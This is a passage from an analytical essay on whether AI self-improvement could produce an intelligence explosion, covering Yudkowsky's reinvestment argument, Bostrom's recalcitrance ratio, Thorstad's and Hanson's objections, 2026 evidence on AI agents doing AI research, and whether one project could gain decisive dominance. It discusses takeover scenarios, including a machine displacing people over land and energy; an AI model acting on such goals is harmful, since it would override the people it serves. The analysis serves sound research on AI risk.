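Ord's theorem describes what a runaway would require, but not how much a machine would improve by working on itself. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calling it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can use its mental work to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which increase the mental work it can do next.

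He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The crucial number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

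The reaction grew at that pace because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been below 1. If the other neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and Fermi's 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky did not mean this as an argument from analogy, but it shows why the return per turn and the time per turn are separate questions, since the same k can produce a reaction slow enough for people to stop by hand or one too fast for them to respond.

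Yudkowsky then described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Gains grow only with the logarithm of the work. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up an economy to which no single system contributes much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
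- **Explosion (k well above 1, with little delay).** One system rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to invent much faster ways of building things.

His main evidence for the third was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more optimization than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically as brains improved. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection also got no better at designing brains over that time. If a process that never improved could keep making progress, Yudkowsky reasoned, one that improves along with its product should accelerate. He added that humans had never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers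 to make their brains larger or faster, so machines may be capable of more than human history suggests.

The fossil record is evidence against a steep barrier just below the human level, but it is weaker evidence about what lies above that level. Yudkowsky called his summary of the record incredibly oversimplified. Selection for intelligence may have been stronger in later species, which would hide a rise in the difficulty of further gains. People also see only a lineage that succeeded, because a stalled one would have produced nobody to study it. And changes that are easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer, or the reverse.

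Bostrom compressed the same question into a ratio in *Superintelligence*. As the online guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it,

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply the effort. If the system later supplies most of it, optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite time.

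Bostrom gave an example of a curve of this last kind. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence on this curve doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity about three days later, at 18 months.

The ratio helps organise the dispute but cannot settle it, because intelligence has no agreed unit and nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is meant to explain. Any history of progress fits the equation if one chooses the recalcitrance to match. The forecast therefore depends on evidence from outside the equation that recalcitrance will stay low as systems improve.

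### Infinite growth and unmanageable growth

The singularity thesis does not depend on an asymptote, since hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Chalmers expected physical limits to stop the process, but saw little reason to think that human minds are near those limits.

Whether people can manage the growth depends on whether they can respond fast enough. In the example with the three-month floor, speed doubles eight times in two years. If a government took two years to pass a law, the machines would by then be 256 times as fast as when it started. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Solomonoff imagined a research community a hundred times larger than that of 1985, and asked readers to picture relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, nuclear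 weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in one year.

A minimum generation time or a distant physical ceiling therefore removes the asymptote but leaves most of the danger. Shrinking gains are a more serious objection, since successive gains of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on compound to only about 21 percent, however quickly they come. Even then, Chalmers argued, machines only a little more intelligent than people could have enormous effects if they were also very fast and very numerous. A critic who claims the growth would be manageable has to show that speed and numbers would also be limited.

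## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in self-improvement

In 1998 Hanson gave a general reason to expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink. An engineer that redesigns itself, starting with the easiest improvements, finds each later one harder. If the difficulty rises faster than the engineer's ability, progress slows. He thought many people understood Vinge's argument by imagining one such engineer making itself 1 percent smarter, and assuming that greater intelligence shortens every mental task and that the next 1 percent is always equally hard to gain. On those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time.

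### Easy improvements come first

Hanson gave everyday examples of self-improvement that slowed or held steady. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady pace. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law because, he wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

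The examples from schooling and IQ are fairly weak. A higher test score may not make anyone a better inventor, and, as Yudkowsky later stressed, people with higher scores cannot redesign their brains. The Moore's law example is stronger because it contains a real loop, in which engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones.

In an early essay, Yudkowsky used Moore's law to argue that self-improvement would accelerate. He imagined machines of human ability taking over hardware research, so that each doubling in speed would take half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's simplest model. Hanson replied on the Extropians list that this argument makes the doubling time depend directly on how much thinking goes into hardware. The number of hardware researchers had grown for half a century, yet the doubling time had not fallen in proportion. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures.

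In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Max More objected that thinking is only part of research. A mind that was merely faster than a human's would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to reach a higher level.

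### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge himself described another way that diminishing returns could prevent a singularity. He asked readers to imagine that 2050 had arrived without one and to explain why this had been obvious all along. He thought the most likely explanation was that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". A millionfold gain in hardware would then improve software only twice as much as a thousandfold gain. Alexander Chislenko similarly worried that if programmers can model a small insect today, a million times more computing power may only give them "a lot of very fast insects".

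The Counterpoint would not by itself stop the self-improvement loop. Suppose software effectiveness S is related to hardware power H by S = ln H. If better software speeds up hardware research so that H grows at a percentage rate proportional to S, then S grows exponentially. The loop stalls only if hardware also gets harder to improve. For example, if H's percentage growth rate is proportional to S/H, S grows only with the logarithm of time.

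Vinge also proposed a test for which future was coming. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programming remained a deterministic kind of engineering, but would expect the singularity if the most powerful systems came from nondeterministic methods closer to biology. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that engineers train instead of writing line by line, so by this test the evidence favours the singularity.

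### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad developed these doubts into five arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that it would then keep improving itself quickly enough to leave humans far behind.

He first argues that the burden of proof lies with advocates of the claim that growth will be sustained at an exponential or faster rate. The claim is extraordinary, so they need strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.

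Secondly, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

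His third argument is about bottlenecks. If engineers make nine tenths of a process instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Self-improvement requires algorithms, chips, factories, minerals and electricity, and any one of them could hold back the others.

The fourth concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

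Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration that found only linear gains in performance from exponential increases in computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

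Thorstad then argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes these difficulties. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, which comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The example therefore shows nothing about whether the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence as if it were the same as the ability to design machines, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not invent the computer.

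Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, to stay low. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too modest to support an intelligence explosion. For example, an AI system could read the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge. Thorstad thinks others, such as a single software insight that leads straight to superintelligence, only restate the hope they are meant to support. To justify his fastest growth curve, Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort had risen enormously, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence.

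### How far these arguments reach

Thorstad's demand for evidence is a good answer to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but a weaker answer to the claim that one is likely enough to prepare for. The arguments from bottlenecks and physical limits imply that growth must slow at some point, but not that it must slow near the human level. Even in the example where a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, research could go up to ten times as fast.

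The fishing-out argument is less damaging than it looks. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Research productivity fell steeply, but if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, it would have far outpaced the rising difficulty, and progress would have accelerated.

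This also weakens part of Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, correcting for the extra effort would change Bostrom's growth rate from I² to about I^1.8, and intelligence would still reach infinity in a finite time. The reply therefore depends on the other correction, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

That claim depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. A well-known candidate is now the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled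 human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's tests, the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. This meets the challenge as he posed it, but the computing power behind the models also grew exponentially, so it does not show that a self-improvement loop could run on better software alone.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that slow progress in software can make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI does arrive. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear when the largest computers can barely run it, so there will be few copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper while programmers struggle. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware is ready. The same money then buys about a thousand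 times as many copies, or much faster ones, on the first day. The difficulty of software, which Allen stressed with his complexity brake, is therefore a reason to expect AI later but also to expect a more abrupt takeoff.

The argument assumes that the cheap hardware can be used for AI research immediately. It also fits recent AI imperfectly, because companies have used more computing power as soon as they could get it, and better hardware helped produce the software. But training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training already has enough machines to run many copies.

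### When growth accelerates

Economists now put the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky into a single equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant research staff produces exponential progress, and if β is above zero, progress slows as A rises.

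If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if the two are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. This is the doomsday equation again, with λ − β in place of B.

The table works through one case on each side, with the first doubling of A taking twelve months in both.

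| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| 5th doubling | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the one before, and the model reaches infinity after 5.3 years. In the second, each takes 23 percent longer. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we cannot tell which one applies from Hanson's observation alone.

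Researchers often state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. Some write φ for 1 − β, so the condition becomes λ + φ > 1. They estimate r from data by counting how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Earlier estimates for language models measured efficiency by the computing needed to train a system, while Tadepalli relies mainly on the computing needed to run one, so values of r from different papers may not be comparable.

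### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The condition λ > β assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, which does not grow in a software-only loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily thinking can replace computing power. Careful thought might let a laboratory run fewer or smaller experiments, or every idea might eventually need a large test.

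Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra thinking can make up for a lack of computing if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if σ is below 1. Suppose that thinking and computing have equal weight in the standard formula and that computing stays fixed. With a σ of 2, ten times as much thinking raises research effort 4.3-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5, the same increases raise it 1.8-fold and 1.98-fold, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

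The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If firms respond to such a change by using much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers are substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58.

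Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Experiments close to the size of the best model need more computing as AI models grow, so progress may depend on how many of these experiments a firm can run. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments. This version of the model therefore all but rules out the explosion that the first version permits.

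The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at most firms, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This particularly undermines the second estimate, which adjusts for training computing and so removes most of the variation in research figures that were calculated from it. The assumption also implies that every firm could run the same number of frontier experiments each year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. The idea behind the second estimate may still be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

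### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects to another assumption in the simple equation, that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

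An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the remaining work still depends on people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates a ratio for each, and both must be above 1.

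- **Efficiency: 1.07.** The computing needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year.
- **Capability: 3.45.** The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

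He then drew the inputs 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 percent of the draws. Estimates of efficiency also disagree the most, by a factor of about ten, and knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

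Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of 1.07 is probably too high. He measures research input by staff alone, but companies also gave their staff more computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, the return to thinking is lower than he estimates, and even a small correction could bring the ratio below 1. His model also leaves out experiments as a possible bottleneck, a question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

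Another correction is needed for methods that help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. If companies find such methods while also enlarging their models, their past progress overstates what they could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and models grow little in that time.

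The capability ratio has more room for error, but its main input is also uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Tadepalli's ratio depends on how fast the horizon grows, not its length, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. With Tadepalli's other figures unchanged, the ratio would fall to 1 if the horizon doubled only every 15 months.

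### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do a measurable part of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

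The effect on the pace of research is smaller than these figures may suggest. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Raising f from 23 to 46 percent lifts that limit from 1.3 to 1.9. Real research also includes longer tasks, and people must check what the agents produce. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs other labour and experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and better data.

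The agents' work also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. AI researchers are therefore still scarce, which is why efficiency matters so much in Tadepalli's model.

Some of the agents' successes follow the pattern that Hanson described. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), agents in March 2026 could improve the best solution to an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional effort would. Further progress then needed a stronger model or better supporting software. This is a self-improvement loop only if the improvements that agents can reach include the ones that produce the next, stronger model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports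 a more demanding test, in which experts judged agents' attempts at research that the experts had done themselves. The test covered only two papers, and the experts knew that AI had written the attempts.

If the self-improvement loop were already compounding, progress should be speeding up, and on some measures it is. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

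A one-time increase in the pace of AI progress can come from a single new method, whereas compounding self-improvement should keep raising the pace as each model helps build the next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace roughly doubled only once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's later speedup might therefore have come from adopting the same method rather than from the work of AI agents.

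Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it cannot easily explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Larger training runs, better methods found by people, and help from AI agents could all explain it, and the loss figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. The loss was also measured on text from OpenAI's own code, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains and reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Software has improved quickly without enormous training runs, which removes one reason to doubt a software loop. But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and his figures do not show what the same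 researchers would have found with a fixed supply of it, or how much of the progress came from AI.

Outsiders could detect compounding only if companies published how much each new model speeds up work on its successor, excluding the effect of growth in staff and computing. A small speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later, because the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI does. This limit rises slowly at first and then steeply, from 2 when AI does half the work to 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

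## Would one project pull ahead of all the others?

A fast takeoff might not lead to a single superintelligence, because rivals could copy the leader's methods or buy its products. Critics questioned this link ten years before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length.

### What dominance would take

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Sandberg discussed "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had proposed superintelligent AI, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as examples. Sandberg thought such a technology would have to meet several conditions:

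- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding or infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing the same technology or a competing one.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not control what other countries developed, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Sandberg expected the first owner of a superintelligence to lack that control too, because its competitors would already have prototypes and years of research.

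He accepted that gaps between groups can widen, since a group that gets one useful technology early is more likely to get the next one early. The gap closes if technology spreads faster than new technology appears. In the 1980s, when few people except the rich had a mobile phone, Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one.

Sandberg also doubted that a small group could lead in every field, because it would need specialists in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. This argument is weaker than his list of conditions, because copies of one AI system that had mastered many specialities could do the work of such a group.

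Nielsen defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being in charge, and he called its arrival highly questionable. He argued that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they occupy different niches, and machines might likewise want something that people do not compete for.

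Nielsen is right that intelligence does not imply ambition. But a machine could displace people without wanting to rule them, if its goals required the land and energy they need. Its owners might also be ambitious even if it was not.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in alternating blog posts in November and December 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, including posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman.

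Yudkowsky expected a "local" hard takeoff, one that would happen inside a single AI system. That system would then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the locality. Hanson's reading of economic history allowed for an economy that doubles every two weeks or so, but he expected the whole economy to grow at that pace.

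Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, and occasionally a set of them improves together very quickly. UberTool plans to spend millions on such a set, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such bursts usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

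The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. Six years later the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

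Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". He argued that Engelbart's tools helped his engineers use their brains but didn't change those brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would also improve the system making the improvements.

The Engelbart case shows that a head start in building tools that improve tools does not guarantee a large lead. It is weaker evidence about machines that do the inventing themselves, because people did the inventing in Engelbart's project, and their abilities stayed much the same.

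Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to choose a comparison. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry as innovations that sped up growth, and analysed it with concepts that economists had tested for decades. Yudkowsky answered that this grouping amounted to nearly all of Hanson's conclusion. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of prediction for AI, but nobody had tested his account of self-improving machines, whereas biochemists had tested their account of poisons many times. Hanson's concepts had a limitation too, since economists had tested them only on economies in which people did the thinking.

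### A few insights or a mass of content

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would determine the size of a lead. Hanson listed about fifteen factors. For example, the best competitor gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins make later ones easier. It gains less if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted them all and added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He expected this factor to matter most.

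Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, the general methods by which a system learns and reasons, and that good architecture came from deep insights. On that view, one team might find the missing insight and pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson put more weight on content, the large stock of particular knowledge and skills that a system accumulates. If he was right, a newcomer would have to acquire a great deal of content, and groups that shared theirs would have the advantage.

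Hanson thought twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would be "nowhere near enough" for a small project to take over the world, even though together they would make the system about a million times more effective. In a 2010 post, he argued that minds are like cities, which work well by getting many details right. For that reason, nobody expects a mathematician to discover a theory of cities and use it to build one vastly better than New York.

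Yudkowsky's favourite example of the content approach was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought the project was hopeless. He argued that if someone replaced the English words in Cyc with meaningless symbols, the system might still count and check simple logic, but nothing would connect the rest of its supposed knowledge to the world.

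*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions posted on the forum LessWrong, counts Cyc as a clear win for Yudkowsky. Later AI systems did not need its database, and by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

The same review gives Hanson the better record on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. In the Jane Street debate, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and possibly only one or two. Hanson wrote afterwards that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This describes the following decade well. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet succeeded largely because its makers trained it on graphics chips, and the computing power behind the largest systems then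 grew enormously.

Yudkowsky later said the spending was huge because researchers had not been able to find more efficient methods. He may be right, and some readers of the review thought that today's algorithms would have helped researchers in 2008 more than today's chips. But the forecast was still wrong, because the leading systems came from companies with enormous data centres, and no small team with a few ordinary computers overtook them.

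The evidence on content is more mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, since the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. Language models later provided evidence for Hanson's view, since they are far more general than a Go program and learn from a large part of everything people have written.

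Yudkowsky nevertheless sees language models as a victory. In 2021 he wrote that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3, a single language model from 2020 that could do many kinds of task. He thought reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because simple systems generalised even more widely than he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* could not find the exact argument he remembered making, but he wrote in 2008 that an AI able to match people at biology research could also learn many other jobs. He contrasted this with a population of specialised AIs, which he took to be the scenario Hanson thought most likely. Today's leading models are general in this sense, since the same model can write software, prove theorems and draft reports.

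Hanson was also right that minds contain a mass of details, but he did not foresee how easily one company could acquire them. A fairly simple training procedure extracts them from text, so nobody has to enter them by hand or wait for a community to collect them. This makes a single winner more plausible than Hanson thought, because a company with a better general system is ahead in many fields at once. The need for vast computing power, however, makes Yudkowsky's version of a single winner less plausible, because a project on that scale is hard to hide and only a few organisations can afford one.

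### Whether improvements spread

A leading project gains little from its improvements if its rivals soon have them too. Yudkowsky thought AI systems would find it hard to share what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, it is as if their thoughts were written in different languages. This could happen even if both run the same code, and different architectures make sharing harder still. He had never seen two designs at a conference on general AI that could plausibly trade knowledge directly. In his view, an AI could therefore change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them.

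Hanson answered that young technologies always come in a wide variety. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, for example. Technologies later converge as developers discover what works and adopt common standards, which makes sharing easier.

AI systems did converge on a common design. Most leading ones are now transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and an improvement to one usually helps others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore sides with Hanson on the sharing of both methods and learned knowledge.

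Several readers of the review disputed its verdict on learned knowledge. Engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, but generally only if the networks began their training together. Developers cannot easily transfer knowledge between language models trained separately, and they mostly train each new model from scratch. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. In a race between companies, though, the spread of methods matters more, because a rival that knows how the leader trained its model can train its own.

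Rivals can also get around the language barrier by training a model on another model's answers, as hobbyists did when they used text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve smaller open models. This works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best system.

Shulman described how a leader might gain by keeping its system private. His example was a project that develops the first emulations able to do skilled work for less than a human salary. The project could run thousands or millions of copies of its own best engineers and set them to improving the emulations. Each improvement would increase the size of its research staff. A rival could not do the same with money alone, because it would still have to hire scarce human experts.

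Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A company that uses its emulations itself gives up the rent others would have paid, so they are no cheaper for the company than for its customers. Its profits also don't make it better than others at finding the next improvement. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that selling the technology would end the monopoly, so even a company interested only in profit might keep the technology private for a while and improve it.

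Hanson's argument works if the leader sells access, because its rivals can then rent the same labour. If the leader refuses, Shulman is right that its rivals cannot buy an equivalent. A long takeoff gives the leader more reason to sell, since it needs income and its customers have time to adapt. As Yudkowsky put it, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and asked for positive reasons to think any particular takeoff would be an exception.

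### What the rise of humans shows

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a local takeoff was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95 percent of their genes, yet only humans build cities. In one post he imagined two observers arguing about the future before any cities existed. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to share in any progress because they are almost as capable as early humans, and cites the economic law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The other observer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's help could save.

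Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because they could not exchange genes with humans. Useful changes to the human brain were genetic, so they could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which limited the advantage of whoever had them first. He asked why improvements discovered by one AI would not soon reach the others.

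One AI will leave the others behind if its advantage over them is like that of humans over chimpanzees. If its advantage is more like that of one human society over another, the others will learn from it. The second comparison fits better because AI systems are software, which people can copy, steal or reinvent far more easily than an ape can acquire a gene.

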